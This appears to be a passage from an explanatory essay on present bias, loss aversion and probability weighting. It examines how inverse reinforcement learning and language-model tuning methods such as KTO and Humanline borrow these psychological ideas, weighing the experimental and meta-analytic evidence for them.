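| Hyperbolic (k = 1) | 1/(1 + kt) | 100 or 55 | 3.2 or 3.4 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.75, δ = 0.99) | 1 today, βδᵗ afterwards | 100 or 81.7 | 55.5 or 60.4 |

An exponential discounter prefers the $110 in both cases. Each extra day reduces the value by the same proportion, so delaying both payments equally cannot change which is better. On the hyperbolic curve, the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first reduces it by only about 3%. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day arrives she takes the $100. A k of 1 is unrealistically steep, since it makes $100 in a month worth about $3 today, but any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal.

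The quasi-hyperbolic, or beta–delta, formula discounts exponentially and applies one extra discount, β, to everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, there is no present bias. Economists use this version most, partly because it puts the whole bias into one number they can estimate.

### Foreseeing the reversal

People who discount in this way may or may not know it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym, where buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30, with one time step between each. Before joining, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once she has paid, the effort is immediate and she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather not do it.

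A naive person doesn't foresee this change of mind, so she buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy one. The sophisticated person doesn't exercise either, because foresight alone doesn't give her self-control, but she can look for a commitment device, such as a friend who will be waiting at the gym. A shop that learned from purchases alone would conclude that the naive person loves gyms and the sophisticated one has no interest in them, although both value exercise equally.

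### How strong the bias is

Estimates of β depend on what people are choosing between. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same method. Participants divide a sum of money, or an amount of tedious work, between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates, and researchers fit β and δ to their choices. The average β was 0.98 or 0.99 for money and 0.88 or 0.91 for effort, depending on the averaging method.

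The less precise studies tended to report stronger bias, which is a common sign that researchers have left out weaker results. Two corrections for this gave a β for effort of 0.90 and 0.93. A third gave 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. The effort estimates came from just nine studies, so it is hard to say which correction to believe.

A larger review, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), covers 86 studies and includes other experimental methods. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimates β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, it estimates β at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and finds no sign of selective reporting. The bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards that people consume. Individual estimates vary widely. In an earlier version of the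 review, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed a bias toward the future.

Money is a poor test of impatience because nobody has to spend it on the day it arrives. Someone who wants a treat today can pay for it from savings and still wait for the larger payment. Watching a video is more like eating than like receiving a payment, so 0.75 is probably the better guide to feeds. At 0.75, a pleasure available now counts for a third more than the same pleasure later. But most of these experiments involved delays of days or weeks, whereas the choice to watch one more video involves delays of seconds or minutes.

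Even a β of 0.75 overturns a plan only when the options are fairly close in value. If a person had already paid and was at the gym, exercising would be worth −16 + 0.75 × 30 = 6.5 to her with no other discounting, so she would go through with it. She would go home only if β were below about 0.53.

Present bias also varies with the type of reward and how certain the outcome is. Cheung, Tymula and Wang tested 697 low-income Chinese high-school students and found strong present bias for both money and food, but a student's bias for one reward was only moderately correlated with their bias for another. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and they chose either two days ahead or just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain. Users of a video feed can't be sure the next video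 will be good, so experiments with guaranteed rewards may overstate their present bias.

A broken plan is weaker evidence of present bias than it looks, because people also learn things between making a plan and acting. A man might plan every evening to take an umbrella the next day, then leave it at home four days out of five after seeing the morning forecast. He is consistent, since getting soaked on the fifth day would be bad enough to justify the plan. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*. If a researcher has only people's rankings of the options before and after they receive new information, then under a standard assumption about preferences the data rule out consistency only when people always reverse their ranking of some pair. Such extreme reversals are rare. Researchers can still detect inconsistency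 if people put a price on each option, because the effects of good and bad news on a consistent person's prices should roughly cancel out.

### Brain scans and marshmallows

If impatience came from its own system in the brain, it would be easier to argue that impatient choices are a kind of interference. In 2004, researchers at Princeton, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon reported evidence for such a system. They scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates from the same day to six weeks later. Several areas, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option paid out that day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. The researchers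 proposed that the first group, the limbic areas, produces β and the second produces δ, which is close to MacLean's division between an emotional brain and a thinking one.

A simpler explanation is that the first group of areas might respond to value in general, since people usually value money today more than money in two weeks. Kable and Glimcher (2007) tested this in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* and found that activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed how much each person valued delayed money, as revealed by their choices. The 2004 experiment had linked all three areas to immediate rewards, but a system that responded only to immediate rewards should not follow the value of delayed ones.

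Some later results also favour a shared system. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward. Other parts of the brain may still help people wait, and *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* suggests that one of them helps people keep their minds on future events. This dispute doesn't affect estimates of β, which come from choices, but it removes a reason to treat the impatient choice as the work of a separate, less trustworthy part of the brain.

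The marshmallow test has encouraged a different inference, that a short test of patience reveals a lasting trait. In experiments that Walter Mischel and colleagues began at a Stanford nursery school in the late 1960s, a child could have one treat at once or wait for a better reward. Follow-ups from the 1980s onwards linked longer waits to better self-regulation in adolescence. *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* explains that this link appeared especially when the treats were in view and the children had to find their own ways of coping.

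In 2018 Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the comparison with a larger sample. In a commentary on *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues (2019) report that the link with later outcomes was weaker than people had assumed and disappeared once Watts and colleagues controlled for family background and early environment. The waiting time therefore adds little to a prediction that already takes the home into account. Patience could still matter, since a good home might help children partly by making them more patient.

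Waiting also depends on trust. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900 in the ordinary version of the test. After an adult had broken commitments to them, they waited 535 seconds in one condition and 394 in another. A child who doubts that the second marshmallow is coming has a good reason to eat the first. Similarly, a customer who always picks instant delivery over a discount may be impatient, or may have had parcels go missing.

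### Limits and bonuses on social media

The most direct evidence about self-control on social media comes from an experiment described in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). According to Brookings' *Digital addiction*, it took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. One intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let people set limits on their own future screen time.

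The option to set limits tested for self-control problems. A person without such problems would have little reason to restrict her future self, but people who could set limits reduced their use substantially, which suggests that many of them had such problems and knew it. The bonus tested for habit. If today's use did not affect tomorrow's, people should have gone back to their old level when the payments stopped, but their use stayed lower. Allcott and colleagues also found that people paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems, which puts them between naive and sophisticated.

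Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model of addiction to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the model, unlike the evidence that limits and bonuses changed behaviour, because nobody can observe how the same people would have behaved with perfect self-control.

A designer could conclude that engagement is an appreciably biased measure of what people want from these apps, but also that treating all scrolling as compulsion would usually be wrong, because self-control problems account for less than half of the use. The average does not identify which 31 minutes a person would give up. Offering limits lets users decide this themselves.

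### Inferring a preference from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues wanted software to make such distinctions from behaviour alone. They object to treating mistakes as random noise, as Bradley–Terry does, because a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake each time. A system that models mistakes only as noise will infer that the person wants to smoke.

In their main example, Alice is walking to lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a donut store. She takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into the second donut branch, which is on the way. This makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along, because the first branch was closer, or if she simply wanted the cafe. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the second branch and reaches the cafe.

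Hyperbolic discounting explains both walks. Suppose that a donut is worth 10 and lunch at the cafe 20, and that k is 1 for each step. The first donut store is 7 steps away, the second is 8, and the cafe is 10 steps by the short route and 13 by the long one. From the start, the cafe is worth 20/11 = 1.82, compared with 10/8 = 1.25 for the nearer donut store, so Alice sets off for the cafe by the short route. At the door of the second store, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe, two steps further, only 20/3 = 6.67. Alice is naive and did not foresee this. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would give in on the short route, so she takes the long one, by which the cafe is still worth 20/14 = 1.43 from the start, more than either donut.

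The software has to work in the other direction, from the walk to the person. It considers a large set of possible people, each with a particular value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate, a level of random noise, and a type: naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | walk) ∝ P(walk | person) × P(person)

The first term on the right is the chance that such a person would take the observed route, and the second is how plausible such a person was beforehand. From Alice's walk, the software infers that she is either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, because she set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the donuts. With the numbers above, her value for the cafe could be anywhere between 13.75 and 30.

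If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The software includes this explanation along with the others, so its conclusion about her preferences depends on the probability it assigns to her having known about the closure.

Evans and colleagues compared the software's inferences with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two walks after earlier evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, 71 people without this evidence wrote their own explanations, mentioning mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The software also ranked temptation lower. In the third, the walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The software gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred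 the cafe, and 54% of 50 judges agreed. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts.

The 54% is close to an even split. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The result does show that many people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. But the software and the judges could agree and both be wrong about a real walker, by inferring temptation where there is none. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

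### If the bias is weak or has another cause

The software's conclusion about Alice depends on how steeply it assumes she discounts. Suppose she follows the beta–delta formula instead, with no discounting apart from β. At the start, everything is in the future, so she heads for the cafe if it is worth more than 10. At the door, she gives in if β times the cafe's value is below 10. With a β of 0.75, the cafe must be worth between 10 and 13.3 to her, and with a β of 0.938, between 10 and 10.7. On the steep hyperbolic curve, it could be worth up to 30. A lunch app that assumed the steep curve might infer a strong hidden wish for vegetables and hide the donuts from someone who likes both about equally.

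Evans and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their software estimates the discount rate instead of fixing it in advance, and it allows for people who don't discount at all. With enough varied observations, it might infer that Alice's bias is mild. One walk is not enough, because a steep discount curve and a very attractive cafe would explain it as well as a gentler curve and a slightly attractive one. The software also couldn't safely use an estimate from Alice's savings account, because people treat money and food so differently.

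Habit would be harder for the software to handle, because none of the imaginary people has habits. If Alice stops at the donut store because she has done so every Tuesday for a year, the software has to attribute this to temptation, taste, a false belief or noise. A test like the bonus in *Digital Addiction* could distinguish habit from temptation. If the store closed for a month and Alice walked past it after it reopened, habit would be the better explanation for her earlier visits, since the closure should not have changed her present bias.

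Alice may also have learned something on the way, such as how long the queue at the cafe was. The software allows for mistaken beliefs about which restaurants are open, but a designer would have to add beliefs about the queue. Or she may be new in town and still learning where to eat. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They assume that the person's choices improve over time, and work out when an observer can recover the person's goals with a guarantee and when no method can. Later choices deserve more trust than earlier ones in that model, but if Alice is present-biased, her hundredth lunch could be as misleading as her first.

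This design relies on present bias being real. Without it, two donut lunches and one cafe lunch would suggest that the person prefers donuts. The method of comparing several explanations of a choice would still work without present bias, since it can use any explanation that a designer can write as a formula.

Like the two-self models, the design contains a value judgement. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as Alice's preferences, so they count what she wanted when she set off for the cafe but not what she wanted at the donut store.

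### What behaviour leaves open

Few researchers in AI alignment have followed up on hyperbolic discounting. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, still assume that people discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate list only three earlier papers in this field that use hyperbolic discounting, including the one by Evans and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022). None of the three establishes how much such methods can reveal about a person's goals, even with unlimited data.

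Skalse and Abate show that the answer is often too little. In the gym example, suppose one naive member has the values given earlier: −1 for the fee, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. Another likes owning a membership, which is worth 1 to her after the fee, but exercising is worth −1 to her and brings her no benefit. At the desk, joining is worth 1 to each of them. At the gym door, exercising is worth −1 to each, and going home is worth 0. They will therefore behave identically however long anyone watches, even if both make random mistakes. Yet without discounting, exercising is worth 14 to the first member and −1 to the second. A helpful fitness app should encourage the first and leave the second alone, but it cannot use its records to determine which is which.

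The problem arises with naive people, sophisticated people, and people who stick to their original plan. Skalse and Abate prove that it occurs in nearly every environment with a definite end, whenever the person weighs the next moment against the present differently from the discounting rule the system would use on their behalf. If both use the same exponential rule, the remaining uncertainty about the person's values doesn't change which plan is best.

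The proof concerns behaviour in one fixed environment, but a designer can sometimes change the environment. Suppose one time step is a day and the app invites both members to book a class a week ahead. The class is worth −16/8 + 30/9 = 1.33 to the first member, so she books it. It is worth −1/8 to the second, so she declines. The app could also ask them whether they wish they exercised more.

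## Loss aversion and the training of language models

Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Like present bias, it can be written as a formula with a number to estimate, which makes it easy to build into software. In 2024, researchers took the formula from experiments on gambling and used it to design KTO, a method for tuning language models on human feedback. KTO performs well, but its standard settings give gains and losses equal weight, so it is unclear how much its success depends on the psychology.

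### One bet and two estimates

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, which is often what they already have. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the theory's value function a precise form. With the median numbers from their participants, it is:

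value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent, 0.88, makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before. The multiplier, 2.25, is the loss-aversion coefficient, usually written λ. If λ were 1, a loss would feel as bad as an equal gain feels good.

Suppose someone offers a woman a coin-toss bet that could lose her $100. If she gives the two sides of the coin equal weight and her loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is 2.25, she should accept only if she could win at least 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88), or about $251. With a λ of 1.31, she would accept for about $136. Researchers have published both values of λ as summaries of how people behave.

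### How loss-averse people are

The λ estimate of 2.25 came from just 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles without real payments, as Brown, Imai and colleagues note in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021). The published version of their review, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The estimate of 1.31 comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018).

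The two reviews differ mainly in what they included. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on bets that mix gains and losses, and only where they could reanalyse the raw data. They fitted a single model to data from 17 articles, which gave 19 estimates. Brown and colleagues took the estimates as each article reported them, from laboratories, surveys, stock markets and television game shows. Refitting the data removes differences caused by the original articles' choice of model, but it leaves out most of the literature.

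An average λ describes a typical person poorly, because a few very loss-averse people pull it up. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues found both a mean and a median for the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. They also found that about 95% of the estimates with a known margin of error were at least 1. Real loss aversion would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency among researchers not to report results below 1.

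Other critics doubt that there is a general tendency to measure. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that scientists kept believing in loss aversion despite contrary evidence, and that the relative impact of gains and losses depends on context. Much of the older evidence came from the endowment effect, in which people demand more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, notes that inertia could also explain this effect. Collins considers risky bets better evidence, but concludes that loss aversion appears mostly when the stakes matter and refusing the bet isn't the same as doing nothing.

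Two replies appeared alongside the critique in 2018. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz agreed that loss aversion was less universal than psychologists had assumed, but thought that Gal and Rucker had played down the strongest evidence for it, that people reject bets with very favourable odds. Tory Higgins and Nira Liberman concentrated on the reference point. Standing still may feel like a loss to someone striving to get ahead and like a gain to someone who fears trouble. Gal and Rucker answered both replies in *Loss Aversion, Intellectual Inertia, and a Call for a More Contrarian Science* (2018).

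In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study that introduced prospect theory in many countries and reproduced most of its results. They acknowledged that this does not show that loss aversion causes people's choices. For example, a person might refuse a coin toss because she dislikes risk of any kind.

λ also depends on which other bets people see. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart offered people sets of even-odds bets and found loss aversion when the possible gains ran higher than the possible losses. When both ranged from $0 to $20, it disappeared. One explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen. If losses go up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $15 loss is among the largest losses, but a $15 gain is below average. Other researchers disputed the analysis. The reply to them, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*,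 maintained that the range affects which bets people accept, and concluded that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

The size of the stakes also matters. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion in 2020 with evidence that it occurs even for small sums. According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Dana Zeif and Eldad Yechiam reproduced this finding with the original procedure. However, they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 people, in which gains and losses were symmetrical and came in random order. Zeif and Yechiam's *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating* (2025) presents evidence that framing makes no difference to cheating, contrary to earlier reports that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain.

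Most experiments on loss aversion describe the odds to participants. Some researchers report that the effect weakens or vanishes when people instead learn the payoffs through repeated experience. Busch and Pachur examine this possibility in *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion*.

The average person is probably somewhat loss-averse about sizeable bets, but nobody has found a degree of loss aversion that holds across situations. Loss aversion is often weak when people have almost nothing at stake and learn what to expect from experience, as raters do when they read many chatbot answers and click thumbs up or down.

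### How KTO works

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it to learn from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad. DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, needs two answers to the same prompt. Good/bad labels are cheaper, and many companies already collect them through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Training works as follows:

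1. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before training, called the reference model.
2. For each labelled answer, the program compares the probability that the model in training would write this answer with the probability that the frozen copy would. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the probability has doubled, the reward is 0.69. If it has halved, the reward is −0.69.
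3. The program estimates a reference point, z. In theory, z is the average reward of all the answers the model would now give to the prompt. Generating those answers would be slow, so the program matches each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative.
4. It computes the value of each answer:

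   value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β × (reward − z))

   value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β × (z − reward))

5. It adjusts the model to increase the total value, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and also appears in the Bradley–Terry formula. The number β, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the curve levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers.

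Suppose an answer has a reward of 12 and z is 2. With both weights at 1, the answer has a value of σ(1) = 0.73 if its label is good and σ(−1) = 0.27 if its label is bad. If a change to the model raises the rewards of all kinds of answers by 3, the answer's reward becomes 15, but z becomes 5, so the value stays the same. To raise the value of a good answer, the model has to learn what distinguishes it from others.

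The exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's original value function would have made training numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the logistic curve instead because it also has diminishing sensitivity on both sides of the reference point. Unlike the original, the logistic curve levels off at both ends. It is also symmetrical, so it lacks the original's much steeper slope for losses.

### What happened to loss aversion

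Loss aversion could still enter through the two weights, but by default both are 1. For datasets with unequal numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × number of good answers) / (λ_U × number of bad answers)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, each good answer should therefore count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. A ratio of 1 treats the two kinds equally overall, and anything higher favours gains. To imitate a λ of 2.25, the ratio would have to be about 0.44. Ethayarajh and colleagues do suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but their reason is that mistakes are costly in those tasks, whatever the raters' attitude to losses.

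KTO's weights also work differently from prospect theory's λ, which applies only to outcomes below the reference point. In KTO, λ_D applies to every answer labeled good, including one that has fallen below the reference point because the model has become less likely to write it. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the weights would match the original λ only once training had given every good answer a positive reward and every bad answer a negative one.

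They tested the parts of the design by changing one at a time. Each time, they trained a version of the language model Mistral-7B on the same data and measured the percentage of correct answers on several tests. The table shows results for two of these tests: BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Version | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 46.3 | 39.0 |
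| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |
| Standard KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| KTO with a concave curve | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| KTO with a straight line | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| KTO with good answers at half weight | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| KTO with good answers at double weight | 45.3 | 43.0 |

Removing the reference point from KTO lowered its score by 3.6 points on BBH and 4.0 on GSM8K, a test of school maths. Using a concave curve, which bends downwards everywhere, lowered the scores by 9.4 and 11.0. DPO uses the same curve, and the concave version of KTO scored about as well as DPO, which suggests that the difference in curves accounts for much of KTO's lead over DPO in this experiment. With a straight line instead of a curve, the BBH score collapsed, although the model still did slightly better on GSM8K than before training.

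The results for loss aversion are discouraging, because two loss-averse versions of KTO did worse than the standard version on both tests. The first gave good answers half weight, so bad answers counted twice as much, which is close to the human average in the larger meta-analysis. It lowered the BBH score by 22 points, though it did slightly better than standard KTO on a programming test. The second used the concave curve, where moving one unit in the wrong direction from the reference point lowers the value about 1.6 times as much as moving one unit in the right direction raises it.

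This experiment doesn't support favouring gains either. A weight of 1.33 on good answers, which is within the recommended range, gave 45.4 on BBH, while a weight of 0.75 gave 50.6. Equal weights did best on both tests, but one model and one dataset cannot establish the best weights.

### Human biases or bad labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods like KTO and DPO work partly because they reflect human biases. They call these methods human-aware losses, by analogy with software that engineers design around the limits of its hardware. A loss is the quantity that training reduces. To count as human-aware, a loss must measure each answer's reward relative to a reference point and pass the difference through a value function that never decreases. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO meets this definition, and so does the central formula of PPO (proximal policy optimization),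 a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

They then compared two human-aware methods with two other methods on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Four methods are too few to show that being human-aware caused the difference, since the methods also differ in other ways. The definition of a human-aware loss is also very broad. It requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so it includes the straight-line version of KTO that scored 6.1 on BBH.

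The same paper also gives an explanation that needs no psychology. The logistic curve is nearly flat far from the reference point, so KTO learns almost nothing from answers there. Suppose a user accidentally taps thumbs-up on a wrong answer. As the model learns from its other examples, it becomes less likely to write such an answer, and the reward falls. With β at 0.1, once the reward is 50 below the reference point, the logistic curve pulls the model towards the answer less than 3% as strongly as it did at the reference point, while the concave curve pulls almost twice as strongly as it did there. KTO therefore gradually stops learning from a label that contradicts the rest of the data, while the label's influence grows under the concave version.

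Real feedback contains many bad labels, so KTO's tendency to ignore them could be a large advantage. But KTO may also ignore correct answers that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more rounds of training to reduce that risk. They expect DPO to do better when the comparisons are clean and consistent.

The KTO paper also proves that when raters contradict each other, DPO can end up favouring the minority's choice if the majority is slim and the original model strongly favoured that choice. A KTO update moves the model towards the majority's choice, but the proof assumes that λ_D and λ_U are equal. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a loss-averse version of KTO, in which λ_D would be larger.

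Flattening may also explain why the straight line failed. With a straight line, training keeps lowering the probability of a bad answer even after it is unlikely enough. Bad answers usually contain plenty of good grammar and some sound reasoning, which the model can lose along with the mistakes. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) describes this kind of damage and proposes penalising the model for making the words of a rejected answer too improbable. The paper justifies the penalty entirely by the damage to the model, without appealing to a theory of how people feel about losses.

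### Humanline and the perception of probability

KTO leaves out a second part of prospect theory, which is that people treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, and in particular tend to overweight extreme outcomes. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses this part to explain why online training usually produces better models than offline training, although it is slower and less stable. Offline methods such as KTO and DPO usually learn from a fixed collection of answers, while online methods have the model write new answers throughout training, score them, and learn from the scores.

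Liu and colleagues illustrate probability weighting with a gamble that pays $100 with a 20% chance and $50 with a 60% chance, so the chance of winning at least $50 is 80%. Suppose a person perceives that 80% correctly but perceives the 20% chance of winning $100 as 30%. The $100 prize then gets a weight of 30%, and the $50 prize gets 80% minus 30%, or 50%. The person overweights the extreme outcome and underweights the middling one.

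They apply this to language models by treating each possible answer as an outcome. They argue that to serve people well, training should use answers about as often as people think the model produces them. Answers the model has just written match those perceived frequencies more closely than answers other models wrote earlier, which would explain why online training works better.

Liu and colleagues extend the argument to clipping, a feature of PPO and its simpler relative GRPO (group relative policy optimization). These methods calculate the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping can stop that token from pushing the model further in the same direction. Engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable. The researchers use probability weighting to derive a procedure that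 rejects tokens at random, and they prove that clipping is a special case of it. They conclude that PPO and GRPO already contain a human perceptual bias.

The theorem shows that one flexible procedure can imitate both human probability weighting and clipping, but not that clipping imitates people. In the step that comes from prospect theory, the random rejections depend on a number γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and describes how strongly people distort probabilities. Liu and colleagues then allow more general settings, and they obtain clipping by letting the setting that corresponds to γ grow without limit. This removes the randomness and leaves only a fixed cut-off, a result that no value of γ between 0 and 1 gives.

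The theory also assumes that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that measuring people's perceptions across the vast number of possible answers is impractical. Even for money, the distortion varies. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people are, on average, too insensitive to differences in probability. But the results depended on how researchers asked the question, and the recorded features of the studies explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity.

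Imai and colleagues discuss two further findings that make it harder to apply results about money to text. Many studies find the opposite distortion when people learn the odds from repeated samples instead of a description, and users learn what a chatbot tends to write from repeated samples. Ryan Oprea also reproduced the usual pattern in 2024 with choices that were just as complicated but involved no risk. The distortion may therefore come from the difficulty of the calculation, which a person reading an answer never has to do.

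Humanline makes two changes to KTO, DPO or GRPO. First, every few steps, the program replaces the reference model with the previous step's version of the model being trained, so that training measures progress from a recent starting point. Second, it clips the probability ratio of every token, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48, before calculating anything else.

On a test of following instructions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained online beat a strong competitor 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the same model trained offline. With the two changes, offline training on the same fixed data did about as well as online training, provided the data were good enough. For GRPO, it was also more than six times as fast. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from clipping.

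Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on mathematics, using a program to check the answers. Ordinary GRPO performed significantly worse when they collected new answers only once every 64 steps, in batches 64 times as large. With Humanline on the same schedule, the model reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as with fully online training. The researchers accept that human perception seems irrelevant to whether an answer is correct, but suggest that accounting for it may still help because mathematical reasoning uses human language.

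That is possible, but a simpler explanation fits both tests. When a model learns from answers that it wrote many steps ago, or that another model wrote, some probability ratios become extreme and can destabilize training. Clipping limits these ratios, and a recent reference model keeps them small. The best clipping range was also the same for instructions and mathematics, which is easier to explain if the range suits the training process than if it reflects how people perceive answers.

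### Where these methods stand in 2026

KTO remains useful to developers who have many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no comparisons between answers. In one of the original experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers, and KTO still did better than DPO. However, KTO is not the usual baseline for new offline methods. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) describe it in their survey of earlier work but test their own method against DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. They add that offline methods often lack the exploration that complex reasoning requires, so developers use online methods such as GRPO for those tasks. Humanline is an attempt to get results similar to those of online methods with less frequent sampling.

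Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, applied KTO's formula to images, tuning a generator on pictures that people had liked or not. They kept the reference point but wrote that "it is unclear if other assumptions about human behavior are applicable", so they tried three curves: a concave one that they called loss-averse, a convex one, and the logistic one. The logistic curve did best, as it had with text.

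Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapted the formula to teach simulated robots from clips of behaviour that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They say the weights on the two kinds of clip reflect loss aversion, but they set the weights from the number of clips of each kind. If a dataset has 900 safe clips and 100 unsafe ones, giving both kinds equal influence means each unsafe clip counts nine times as much as a safe one. If the numbers were reversed, each unsafe clip would count one ninth as much as a safe one, even if people were just as averse to collisions.

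### Testing whether the psychology matters

In all these designs, "loss aversion" is a label for weights that developers set by trial or by counting examples. The reference point and the S-shaped curve come from psychology, but developers can keep these forms because they improve test scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves think that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. Correcting every number from 1992 would require no change to the standard KTO program.

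The premise that these methods work because they match human perception matters when someone uses it to decide what to do next. Liu and colleagues, for instance, ask whether developers should set γ separately for each user. That would make sense if γ describes how a user perceives answers, but there would be little reason to try it if clipping only stabilizes training.

Developers could test KTO's explanation without human raters by training models on maths problems labelled by an automatic checker, once with the logistic curve and once with the concave one. They could then repeat the training after flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels at random. If the logistic curve does better only when some labels are wrong, and its advantage grows as more are flipped, the advantage comes from ignoring mislabelled examples. If the advantage is just as large with perfect labels, neither bad labels nor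 the biases of human raters can explain it.

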